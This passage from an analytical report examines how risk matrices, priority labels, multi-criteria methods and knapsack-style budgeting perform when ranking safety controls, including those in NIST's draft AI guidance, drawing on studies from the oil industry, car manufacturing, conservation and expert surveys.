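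The researchers found a reversal only after generating four artificial hazards from a curve they had fitted to the data. Two of these were rated Medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, although both risks were smaller than that of TT virus, which was rated Low. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that the theoretical problem was real but had limited practical scope in this case. Their matrix's logarithmic scales, with each category about ten times the one before, probably helped limit the problem. Lines of equal risk are straight diagonals on such scales, so diagonal bands of colour can follow them fairly closely. The sample was also small, with twelve infections, and only two of the matrix's four ratings occurred in it.

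### Thirty papers from the oil industry

To see whether practitioners make these mistakes, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed how petroleum engineers use matrices (*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, presented in 2013 and published in 2014). They searched OnePetro, a database of the industry's technical papers, and found 527 results. They removed 120 papers from before 2000, then kept only those that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, which left 68. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30.

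| Problem | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Colours that break at least one of Cox's rules | 30 of 30 |
| Range compression | 30 of 30 |
| Categories open to different interpretations | 29 of 30 |
| Scores that cluster in the middle of the scale | 6 of the 6 with enough data |

The counts for the first two problems are less damning than they look, because any matrix compresses ranges and Cox's rules are so restrictive that a designer who had never heard of them would almost certainly break one. More worryingly, eight of the papers had a layout in which a yellow cell could hold a larger expected loss than the red cells. In Thomas and colleagues' example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million, while a 45% chance of losing $25 million is red, with an expected loss of $11.25 million.

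Category definitions varied a great deal between papers. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another. Numerical definitions may not fully solve this. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by Budescu and colleagues (2009) in which participants had guidelines defining "very likely" as a probability above 0.9, but still assigned it values from 0.43 to 0.99.

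To measure clustering, the researchers counted how many scores fell between the ends of the scale. In the six papers with enough data, 83% of probability scores and 52% of consequence scores did. An even spread across a five-point scale would put 60% in the middle three categories, so only the probability figure suggests that people avoided the extremes. Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, found a similar pattern in other industry data, with likelihood ratings clustered in the middle and consequence ratings systematically too high.

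Thomas and colleagues' best evidence shows how easily the ranking changes. They took a drilling example from the trade magazine *World Oil*, with three things that could go wrong in a section of a well, and scored each for likelihood and cost on six-point scales. In the rising version, 6 is the most likely or most costly category, and the highest product ranks first. In the falling version, 1 is the most likely or most costly, and the lowest product ranks first. The industry uses both, and five of the 30 papers used falling scores.

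| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Rising scores | Falling scores | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (2nd) | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (3rd) | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (1st) | $2.5 million |

A blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from the well, goes from last to first when the numbering changes direction. Nothing about the well is different. With these figures, its expected loss is about twice that of either other outcome, so the more common rising scale gives the worse answer. (The $50 million is an assumption, because the top loss category has no upper limit.)

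The boundaries between categories mattered just as much. The researchers set each probability boundary at a fixed multiple of the one below it, starting from 1%, and then varied the multiple. With rising scores, the well-control problem ranked first when the multiple was 2.15 and last when it was 2.20. The larger multiple moved one boundary from 9.9% to 10.6%, which put the problem's 10% probability in a lower category, though few experts could defend choosing one boundary over the other.

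Thomas and colleagues also calculated a "lie factor" for nine of the papers, which is the proportional change in the real quantity from one category to the next, divided by the proportional change in the score. In the drilling matrix, the midpoint rises by 380% from the third loss category to the fourth, from $625,000 to $3 million, while the score rises by a third, from 3 to 4. The lie factor is 11.4. The averages for the nine papers ranged from about 1 to 5,935. Large values are unavoidable when categories grow by multiples and their scores grow by ones. They do no harm if people use the scores only as names for the categories, but they matter when people multiply the scores as if they were quantities, which is common in the industry.

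The 30 papers are published demonstrations, so they may differ from what oil companies do in private, where engineers may notice an absurd ranking and overrule it. The study shows that a matrix can give opposite advice for reasons unrelated to the risks, but it cannot show how often anyone acted on that advice. It did not track budgets or count accidents. Thomas and colleagues looked for published evidence that matrices improve decisions and found none.

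### How people read the ratings

Until recently there was little experimental evidence on how well people understand risk matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments that the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication ran with members of the British public.

In the first, 1,426 people were told about two hypothetical flood risks, A and B. Some saw the risks on a standard matrix with rectangular cells, some on a matrix with square cells, and some on a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high end. A control group read a short paragraph of text instead. Each likelihood category was about five times as likely as the one before. After some simple questions about reading the display, participants answered 18 harder ones, such as which of two flood-prevention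 measures had reduced likelihood more.

People did well on the simple questions, averaging about 6.5 to 6.8 out of 8. On the harder ones, those with the standard matrix averaged 7.6 out of 18 and those with only the text averaged 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those with the logarithmic matrix averaged slightly higher, at 7.75. People could find a risk on the grid, but most struggled to judge how much larger one risk was than another.

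The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changed the numbers on the scales. Half the participants saw categories numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Although the researchers told both groups that each category was five times the one before, the group that saw 1 to 5 averaged 7.6 out of 18, and the group that saw 1 to 625 averaged 10.4. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which the second group could read directly from the scale, but most of that group's advantage remained when the researchers excluded those questions.

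The grid contributed much less than the numbers. Among people who saw the multiplying numbers with a separate key, the average was 10.9 with plain text, 10.3 with the standard matrix and 10.1 with the logarithmic one. A Winton Centre leaflet, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* (Sutherland and Protopopescu), compares 7 out of 18 for the usual design with 11 for a redesigned matrix with larger cells and multiplying numbers. Most of that gain probably came from the numbers, since a standard grid with the same numbers on its axes averaged 10.9.

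The leaflet also reports experiments in which people preferred actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, a bias that was strongest among the most numerate. It doesn't give sample sizes or the size of the effect. On the NHS grid, a control that lowers a risk's score from 8 to 6 changes its grade from High to Moderate, while one that lowers another risk from 25 to 15 leaves it Extreme. Someone who wants to show progress has a reason to choose the first control, even if the second prevents far more harm.

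These participants were not professional risk managers, and they compared only one or two invented risks at a time. In one analysis from the second experiment, the 359 of 1,260 people who had used matrices before did comparatively well with the standard design, so training may reduce the problem.

### From matrices to lists of controls

Range compression applies fully to a list of controls. In the Secure column of NIST's draft, 36% of all possible pairs of outcomes share a label, so the labels cannot be used to choose between the two outcomes in those pairs. A team that can implement only ten of the 23 High outcomes needs another way to choose them.

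Cox's figure of less than 10% comes from the geometry of a grid in which two factors multiply, so it does not apply to a one-column list. In such a list, experts can in principle rank the controls directly by value and divide the ranking at two points, which would make every High control worth more than every Moderate one. NIST's labels order the other 64% of pairs in Secure, and every one of those orderings could be right if the experts judged well. Any mistakes would come from their judgement or from unclear definitions.

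Priority labels for controls can be reversed in the same way, because a control's value is the product of two factors, the size of the risk it addresses and the share of that risk it removes. Suppose a panel rates each factor as high or low, with cut-offs at $50 million and 50%, and combines the ratings using the two-by-two matrix. A control that removes 5% of a $70 million expected loss is rated Medium and saves $3.5 million. One that removes 45% of a $30 million expected loss is rated Low but saves $13.5 million. This could easily happen in AI if the largest risks are the ones that existing safeguards reduce least. NIST has not said that its experts combined ratings this way, so the example shows a flaw in one method of assigning labels, not necessarily in the draft.

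The problem with mixing rising and falling scores also arises only when two numbers are multiplied. NIST's draft uses 1 for High and 3 for Foundational, so lower numbers mark higher priority. This causes no trouble if people only read down the list, but it would matter if a company multiplied those numbers by its own scores for urgency or exposure. Sensitivity to boundaries affects even a plain list, because a small change in wording could move a control near the line between High and Moderate a long way in the queue. NIST's labels do not seem to cluster in the middle, since Moderate is no more common than Foundational.

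The Winton Centre's experiments suggest that readers will tend to see 1, 2 and 3 as equal steps, even after being told otherwise. This applies to AI controls only by analogy, because no one in the experiments ranked controls. The researchers could label the flood risks 1, 5 and 25 instead because they knew that each category was five times the last, but nobody yet knows the equivalent numbers for High, Moderate and Foundational AI controls.

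## How one label combines several criteria

A control can do a lot of good and still be expensive, slow to install, unreliable or a nuisance to users. Anyone who gives it a single label has to trade these things off. NIST's definitions mix importance, urgency and sequence, so readers have to guess how this was done. People who use multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria, have to write the trade-offs down. Some MCDA methods add up scores, while others test each option against a list of standards. Either kind can produce labels such as High, Moderate and Foundational.

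### Adding up scores

The simplest model is the additive value function. An analyst scores every option on each criterion, usually from 0 for the worst option on the list to 100 for the best, and gives each criterion a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The overall value of option a is then:

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

Here v₁(a) is the option's score on criterion 1 and w₁ is that criterion's weight. To get labels, the analyst picks cut-offs, for example High for 60 and above, Moderate for at least 40 but below 60, and Foundational for below 40.

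Adding scores requires equal steps on each criterion's scale, so ranking the controls on each criterion isn't enough. It also assumes that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the control's scores on the others. This assumption fails for effect and reliability, because extra reliability is worth more in a control that prevents large losses. An analyst would do better to multiply those two into an expected effect before scoring.

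### Why a weight depends on the range

In an additive model, the weight on speed is the value of moving from 0 to 100 on the speed scale. That value depends on how slow the slowest control is and how fast the fastest is, so a panel can't set weights just by asking how important each criterion is.

In swing weighting, the panel judges that move directly. It imagines a control that is as bad as the worst on the list on every criterion, and picks the one criterion it would most like to raise from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points. The panel scores each of the other swings out of 100 by how much it is worth in comparison, then divides each score by the total so that the weights sum to 1.

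In this invented example, each control on a list cuts expected loss by $1 million to $5 million a year and takes two to four months to install. The table shows two of them.

| | Access limits | Misuse filter |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in expected loss | $4 million | $2 million |
| Time to install | 4 months | 2 months |
| Score for effect | 75 | 25 |
| Score for speed | 0 | 100 |
| Total with equal weights | 37.5 (Foundational) | 62.5 (High) |
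| Total with swing weights | 66.7 (High) | 33.3 (Foundational) |

The equal weights come from a panel that considers effect and speed equally important, which sounds reasonable. But the whole range on speed is only two months. For a control in the middle of the list, worth $3 million a year, a two-month delay loses $500,000. Going from the least to the most effective control gains $4 million a year, eight times as much, so the swing weights are 8/9 for effect and 1/9 for speed. They exchange the two labels. A direct calculation agrees with them: in the first year the access limits would work for eight months and save about $2.7 million, while the filter would work for ten and save about $1.7 million. (The $3 million is an approximation, since delay costs more for a control that does more.)

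If the panel adds a control that takes ten months to install, the access limits, at four months, rise from 0 to 75 on speed. With equal weights, their total doubles to 75, which moves them from Foundational to High and puts them ahead of the filter, though neither control has changed. A panel that recalculated the swings would find that eight months' delay costs $2 million, half the value of the swing in effect. It would then weight effect at 2/3 and speed at 1/3, giving the access limits 75 and the filter 50, the same order as under the earlier swing weights.

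Even so, the filter has moved from Foundational to Moderate, because a score of 0 now stands for a much slower control. Correct weights preserve the order of the controls, but adding a control can still change their labels. A guide that uses cut-offs therefore also needs scales with fixed ends, such as 0 and 12 months.

All this requires estimates of the swings, and these would be rough for many AI controls. A panel that can only rank the swings can still derive weights from the ranking, and such weights often perform well. But it has to rank swings, or it will make the same error again.

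### Sorting by standards

ELECTRE TRI assigns options to ordered categories by comparing each option with reference profiles, rather than by adding its scores (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2020, *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*). A profile is in effect a list of standards, one for each criterion. In the original version, one "limiting profile" separates each category from the one below, so three labels need two profiles.

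The profile for High might look like this:

| Criterion | Standard for High | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Saves at least $3 million a year | 30% |
| Cost | At most $1 million | 20% |
| Speed | Installed within six months | 20% |
| Reliability | Works in at least 90% of tests | 20% |
| Side effects | Slows the product by at most 5% | 10% |

A control gets the label if the standards it meets carry enough of the total weight, say 70%, and no criterion vetoes it. This required share is called the cutting level. A control that doesn't qualify is then compared with the Moderate profile. The full method also gives partial credit for narrowly missing a standard.

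The weights here work like votes rather than measures of the value of a swing, so the size of a success doesn't count. A control that saves $30 million gets the same 30% as one that saves $3 million. A control that saves only $50,000 a year but is cheap, quick, reliable and unobtrusive gets exactly 70%, which is enough for a High label. A veto can prevent this, for instance by barring any control that saves less than $1 million from the top label, but someone has to add that rule.

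ELECTRE TRI never compares the controls with one another, so adding a slow control to the list cannot change another control's label. It also works with criteria that nobody wants to convert into a common unit. But it requires many parameters. With five criteria and three labels, a panel must set ten standards, five weights, a cutting level and up to 15 thresholds for near misses and vetoes, or up to 31 numbers in all.

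*Electre Tri-Machine Learning Approach to the Record Linkage Problem* (2015), which applies the method to matching database records, treats choosing these parameters as a main difficulty and suggests estimating the profiles from a training set of cases. A training set of AI controls would be hard to assemble because people would first have to agree on the right labels. A newer variant that Bouyssou and colleagues analyse allows several limiting profiles at each boundary, so a control could be rated High either for being very effective or for being cheap and quick. That is probably closer to how experts think, but it requires justifying even more numbers.

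### When adding an option reverses the order

Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) is among the most widely used methods of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). People compare options two at a time, saying how many times better one is than the other on a scale that runs up to 9. The method turns these ratios into priorities. In its original "distributive" mode, the options' priorities under each criterion add up to 1.

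In 1983 Belton and Gear showed that this sharing can cause rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the example with three equally weighted criteria. The final two columns follow from the scores.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Priority | Priority once the copy joins |
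|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

B ranks first until a copy of it is added. On criterion 1, B's share of the total then falls from 9/11 to 9/20, because the copy scores the same as B. A's strength is on criterion 2, where the copy scores poorly, so A's share falls only from 9/11 to 9/12. If A stood for access limits and B for a misuse filter, adding a second vendor's identical filter would move the access limits to the top of the list.

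Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, give two replies. The practical one is to use AHP's "ideal" mode, which divides each score by the best score on that criterion. They write that rating options one at a time in this mode always preserves rank. In the example, B would beat A by 2.11 to 2.00 with or without the copy. They add that all known AHP software offers this mode, and that the modes usually give the same results unless the list contains copies or near copies.

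The other reply is that some reversals are reasonable. A woman in a small-town shop slightly prefers hat a to hat b. Then the clerk finds a second hat identical to a, and she buys b to avoid meeting someone in the same hat. Her choice makes sense because another customer might buy the duplicate. Adding a second filter to a company's shortlist doesn't change how many attacks the original would block, so the hat example mostly doesn't apply to controls. It would apply if so many companies used one filter that attackers concentrated on beating it, but then a team should score popularity as a separate drawback.

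The argument about copies rests on a disagreement about weights. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called AHP's rankings arbitrary and blamed the principle that people can set the weights on criteria independently of the options being compared. The panel made this mistake with speed. Saaty and colleagues object to treating weights as "scaling constants" and hold that weights represent importance.

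Peng and colleagues side with Saaty. They try to show that a repair Belton and Gear later proposed, which adjusts the weights as options join, fails too. Their example uses different numbers from those above. They start with equal weights and only option A on the list, then add B and then C, and A finishes behind B by 63 to 67. When they start with only B, A finishes ahead by 28 to 18. But the equal weights set the trade-offs relative to A's performance in the first run and relative to B's in the second. Different trade-offs can easily produce different rankings, so the example seems to support Dyer's point more than Saaty's.

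Reversals also have other causes, and AHP isn't the only method that produces them. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, found one in a NASA exercise on a planned space station near the Moon. Astronauts compared 20 features of the living quarters in pairs and marked only which was more important, or that the two were tied. NASA then scored "more important" as 2, a tie as 1 and "less important" as 0.5. Mazurek and Calvo took six of the features and replaced the 2 with other values, keeping the astronauts' judgements the same. Trash removal ranked third and a table fourth when the value was 2 or 3, but they swapped places when it was 4 or more.

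The top two kept their places, and the gap between the other pair was already small (0.163 against 0.162), so the reversal would have done little harm. Calculating the priorities with geometric means instead tied trash removal and the table at every value, and Mazurek and Calvo proved that this method can never produce this kind of reversal. The eigenvector calculation that AHP normally uses ranked one above the other, even though the astronauts had supplied only an order.

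### How carmakers replaced a multiplied score

Industry has already moved from a numerical score to three labels in one large field. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a product or process can fail and deciding which to deal with first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces the method to 1949 and says that Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. A team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often its cause occurs, and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, from 1 to 1,000, and teams traditionally start with the highest-numbered failures.

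This formula has the same fault as every score that multiplies ordinal ratings, with three factors instead of two. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products, so many unlike failures tie. The formula also treats the factors as interchangeable. For example, a failure that threatens lives but is easy to catch (10 × 6 × 2) scores 120, the same as one that customers barely notice but inspectors nearly always miss (2 × 6 × 10).

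In 2019 the main US and German car industry groups, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the number with an "action priority" of High, Medium or Low. A team looks up its three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. High means that the team must improve its controls or document a strong reason why the existing ones are enough. Medium means that it should do one or the other, and Low requires nothing. These rows follow from the version of the table that Barsalou prints:

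| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 | Medium |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Low |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | High |

The table fixed the problem of interchangeable factors. Teams no longer multiply ordinal scores, and people can see and dispute the extra weight on severity. The gain is limited because careful teams already had a workaround. The trade magazine Quality Digest points out that the earlier approach required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. The table also improves on that approach by tying each label to a duty, which NIST's draft doesn't do, so a team knows what it has to do about a High.

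The label compresses the range more than the old number did. The first and last rows of the table are both High, and the method can't rank one above the other, whereas the old number distinguished 100 from 1,000. Every failure with an occurrence score of 1 is Low, even at the top severity and with almost no chance of detection. That is sensible if a 1 means that engineers have designed the cause out, but for an AI system it might only mean that nobody has seen the failure yet.

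The lookup table also leaves out what an action would cost and how much it would improve things. Barsalou stresses that an action priority ranks actions and does not state a level of risk, but the table's only inputs are still the severity, occurrence and detection of the failure as it stands. Two failures can both be labelled High even if one needs a $5 sensor and the other a complete redesign.

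Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of scores to test whether the labels reduce work. Of these, 3,199 were High, while 5,141 had a risk priority number of at least 100, a common threshold for action. A team that acts only on High failures would therefore address 38% fewer failures than one that uses the threshold. If it also acts on Medium failures, as the handbook expects unless the team can justify its current controls, it no longer has fewer to address. The threshold would also have required action on 625 of the failures labelled Low. Real scores would not be random, and Barsalou counted actions and did not measure whether the resulting cars are safer.

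### What experts said about AI measures in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey meant to identify which AI safeguards deserve priority. The survey covered 27 measures taken from the literature, and 76 of the 303 experts invited completed it. For each measure, respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, serious threats to public safety such as biological or nuclear weapons, and harmful discrimination. They also chose the combination of ten measures they thought would work best.

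Two criteria determined the eight priority measures: the strength of agreement in all four risk areas and how often experts included the measure in their lists of ten. All eight had more than 50% agreement in every area and appeared in more than 40% of the lists.

| Measure | Agreement, lowest to highest risk area |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
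| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| External assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59–79% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 51–78% |
| Input and output filtering | 51–84% |

These percentages measure how many experts agree, not how large an effect would be. If 91% of experts agree that incident reporting would help, the benefit could still be small, and a measure that 55% believe in could help far more if they are right. With 76 respondents, a figure of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten points even in a random sample, which this was not. The order within the eight therefore means little, and the spread across risk areas is more informative. Support for filtering varied by 33 points depending on the risk, which a single "priority" label doesn't show.

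The survey left out several criteria that matter to a budget-holder. Uuk and colleagues say that they did not fully consider costs. They also told respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator oversaw it, so the ratings leave out most of the question of how reliable the measures would be in practice. At least 97% of experts were counted as rating each of the eight measures feasible because they did not tick a box saying that the science or technology was too immature. People from industry, who are the most likely to know what the measures cost, made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of respondents. The answers reflect opinion in the summer of 2024, when the leading models were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation.

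*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Delphi study with a much larger panel of 272 participants, held over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers. The study ranks 24 risks but not the measures against them, and the researchers call for a similar study of mitigations.

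The panel did estimate the combined effect of mitigation. If organizations and governments carried on as they were, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, only five risks stayed above 10%. The figures are averages of subjective judgements, and the researchers warn that small changes in their definitions could move a risk across the 10% threshold. Because the experts judged the mitigations as a package, a company cannot use the figures to work out how much of the improvement would come from audits and how much from filters.

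## Why funding controls in label order can waste a budget

A team that funds controls in label order can waste much of its budget, even when controls with higher labels always reduce expected loss more, because one expensive control can use up money that would have paid for several cheaper ones.

### The budget as a knapsack

Mathematicians call this kind of choice a knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag that can hold only so much. Here the items are controls, the value of each is the expected loss it removes, and the capacity of the bag is the budget:

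maximize b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B, where each x is 0 or 1

In this formula, b₁ is the expected loss that control 1 removes, c₁ is its cost, and B is the budget. x₁ is 1 if the team funds control 1 and 0 if it doesn't. Adding the benefits assumes that each control removes the same amount of loss whatever other controls are in place. This is often untrue, but assuming it makes the effect of cost easy to see.

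Some security researchers already plan this way. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that collects candidate safeguards for the most likely attack routes, then solves a knapsack problem to choose which to fund in one planning cycle.

Here is a small invented case, with all amounts in units of $100,000 and a budget of 10:

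| Control | Label | Cost | Expected loss removed | Removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 8 | 40 | 5 |
| B | Moderate | 4 | 28 | 7 |
| C | Moderate | 3 | 24 | 8 |
| D | Foundational | 3 | 18 | 6 |

The labels rank the benefits correctly, but a team that follows them spends 8 of its budget of 10 on A, can't afford anything else and removes 40. B, C and D together use the whole budget and remove 70. Following the labels therefore gives up 30 of a possible 70, or 43%, because the only High control is also the worst value for money.

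Subtracting cost from benefit doesn't help, because the net benefits (32 for A, 24 for B, 21 for C and 15 for D) follow the label order again. A positive net benefit shows that a control is worth buying, so a team that could raise its budget to 18 should buy all four. With a fixed budget, buying A means giving up whatever the same money would have achieved elsewhere. Pannell Discussions reports 1,000 simulated funding rounds, each with 100 projects and enough money for a tenth of them. Ranking by benefit minus cost lost 12% of the achievable benefit, and ranking by benefit alone lost 19%.

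### When benefit per cost gives the best plan

Ranking the four controls by benefit per cost gives C, B, D, A, and funding them in that order buys the best set. George Dantzig proved in 1957 that this method always finds the best set if a team can fund part of a control and get the same fraction of its benefit. Martello and Toth give the argument in *0-1 Knapsack problem*. Suppose a plan spends a dollar on a control that yields $5 of benefit per dollar, while one that yields $7 per dollar is not fully funded. Moving the dollar to the second control gains $2, so the original plan was not the best.

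Many controls must be funded in full or not at all, and in those cases the method can fail. In the next table, the team works down each list and skips any control it can't afford.

| Budget | Removed in label order | Removed in benefit-per-cost order | Most that any plan removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 52 | 52 |
| 10 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 11 | 64 | 70 | 70 |
| 15 | 92 | 70 | 92 |
| 18 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

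With a budget of 15, funding controls in label order does better than funding them in order of benefit per cost. Label order covers A, B and C and uses the whole budget. In benefit-per-cost order, 10 is spent on the three cheaper controls, and the remaining 5 is not enough for A.

Martello and Toth show that the shortfall from ranking by benefit per cost is at most the benefit of the first control that doesn't fit. Here that control is A, with a benefit of 40, and the actual shortfall is 22. The shortfall is a small share of the best possible total when every control costs little compared with the budget. For example, *The Knapsack Problem* (Chekuri and Fox, 2009) shows that if no control costs more than 5% of the budget, the method achieves at least 95% of that total.

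Buying items in order of their ratio of value to cost can miss most of the available value. Suppose the budget is 100 and there are two items, one that costs 1 and is worth 2, and another that costs 100 and is worth 100. The first item has the better ratio, but buying it leaves too little for the second, so the total is 2 instead of 100. Comparing the plan this method produces with the most valuable single item, and choosing the better of the two, guarantees at least half the best possible total. An AI company considering one very large project, such as rebuilding the servers that hold its model weights, should make at least this comparison.

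A company can also solve the problem exactly, although estimating the benefits is harder than doing the calculation. Twenty controls have about a million possible combinations, which a computer can check in moments. For longer lists, a standard method builds up the answer one control at a time for every possible budget. With 106 controls and a $10 million budget in steps of $10,000, that takes about 106,000 small calculations.

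According to Pannell Discussions, the denominator of a benefit-cost ratio should include only costs that come out of the limited budget, and a team should subtract any other costs from the benefit. In its example, a project yields $10 million, takes $2 million from the programme and costs other people $1 million, so the correct ratio is 9/2, or 4.5, rather than 10/3. A misuse filter could fit this pattern if the safety team pays to build it and the product division pays for the extra computing. If the running costs come out of a second fixed budget, no single ratio is strictly correct, though Pannell found that adding the two costs together was a reasonable approximation. A team with plenty of money but too few engineers should presumably divide the benefit by engineers' time instead.

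### Cox on labels, scores and budgets

In the 2008 article that set out the three rules for colouring risk matrices, Cox also concludes that an organization can't use a matrix's categories to allocate resources effectively among countermeasures. Writing a price beside each label would alert a team to controls like A, but it wouldn't be enough to identify the best plan. If A removed 80 instead of 40, its label and cost would be the same, but the best plan would be to buy A alone.

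In Cox's 2012 simulations, the index of risk reduction per unit of cost did far better than simple risk scores and fell short only with the smallest budgets. That exception is expected from the knapsack results, since each item takes up a large share of a small budget.

In a 2009 article on hazard ranking, Cox objects more generally to working down any list. When the benefits of different activities are uncertain and tend to rise and fall together, a ranked list can miss the best set of activities even if every score is right. A team that especially wants to avoid a very bad year might prefer two controls that are unlikely to underperform for the same reason over the two with the highest scores.

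### A simulation based on real projects

The best figures on how much benefit is lost by ignoring cost come from conservation. In *Testing metrics to prioritise environmental projects*, Pannell and Gibson (2014) started from 129 real projects, nearly all Australian. They recorded the value of what each project would protect, how much difference the project would make, how far people would adopt the changes it needed, its chance of failure, the delay before any benefit, and its cost. They then generated sets of 100 artificial projects with similar characteristics, ranked each set by various methods, and compared the results with a ranking by true benefit divided by cost. They repeated this 1,000 times for each method. The table shows the average percentage of achievable benefit that each method lost, with budgets given as percentages of the cost of funding every project.

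| Ranking method | 2.5% budget | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True benefit, ignoring cost | 35 | 31 | 26 | 18 | 9 |
| Ignoring cost and how much difference the project makes | 45 | 40 | 33 | 24 | 13 |
| Benefit per cost, with large errors in the benefit estimates | 13 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Random choice | 89 | 87 | 81 | 72 | 55 |

The first row is the closest match to a list of correct priority labels, but it overstates how well they would perform. The simulated ranking put all 100 projects in exact order of benefit, whereas three labels would leave most of that order unknown. The second row is closer to labels that reflect the size of a risk but not how much a control would reduce it. Both rankings do far better than random choice, so a team that has good labels and nothing else should use them.

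For the third row, Pannell and Gibson added random errors, with a standard deviation of 30%, to every part of the benefit estimate. Ranking by these faulty estimates and the true costs still lost much less than ranking by perfect estimates of benefit with no costs. This is some evidence against the common argument that labels are needed because nobody can estimate benefits well enough to calculate anything, but it may not extend to AI controls. An estimate of how far a filter reduces the chance of a biological attack could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, far beyond the errors in the simulation. Pannell and Gibson also assumed that everyone knew the costs exactly.

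The losses were large because project costs varied widely. The average project cost $6.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.8 million, and the expensive projects were no more beneficial than the cheap ones. Pannell and Gibson note that ignoring cost would do less harm in a programme with a narrower range of costs. We don't know how widely the costs of AI controls vary, but the range is unlikely to be narrow for a list that includes both writing an incident plan and securing a data centre.

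### Diminishing returns

Many controls can be applied in part, although the discussion so far has treated them as all or nothing. The first part usually achieves the most. A company that limits access to its model weights can begin by removing access for hundreds of people who never needed it, which costs little and closes off many routes to theft. Later, it may spend the same amount to deal with a few unusual accounts.

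Suppose each tenth of a High control costs $100,000. The first tenth removes $1.9 million of expected loss, and each later tenth removes $200,000 less than the one before, down to $100,000 for the last. Each tenth of a Foundational control costs the same but removes half as much as the corresponding tenth of the High control, from $950,000 down to $50,000. The whole High control removes twice as much expected loss as the whole Foundational control, but the first tenth of the Foundational control removes nine and a half times as much as the last tenth of the High control.

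NIST's draft makes Moderate outcomes the next priority "after implementing" the High ones. Applied strictly to these two controls, a rule of that kind would have the team finish the High control before it starts on the other:

| Budget | Removed by finishing High first | Most that any split removes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $11.65 million |
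| $1.5 million | $13.75 million | $14.15 million |
| $2.0 million | $15.0 million | $15.0 million |

Funding the High control first is the right choice for the first $500,000. After that, the next tenth of the High control removes less than the first tenth of the Foundational control would. With $1 million, the best plan buys seven tenths of the High control and three tenths of the Foundational one. Finishing the High control first loses about 14% of what the team could have achieved.

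The same reasoning applies when a vendor sells a control in several versions. Suppose a basic filter costs 2 and removes 20, the full version costs 6 and removes 36, and an audit costs 4 and removes 20. With a budget of 6, buying the basic filter and the audit removes 40, while buying the full filter removes 36. The full filter has a better overall ratio than the audit, removing 6 per unit of cost against 5, but upgrading from basic to full costs 4 and removes only 16 more, or 4 per unit. Špačková and Straub, engineers at the Technical University of Munich, show that analysts who define benefit-cost ratios inconsistently can end up with inferior plans, especially when several parts of a system share a limited budget.

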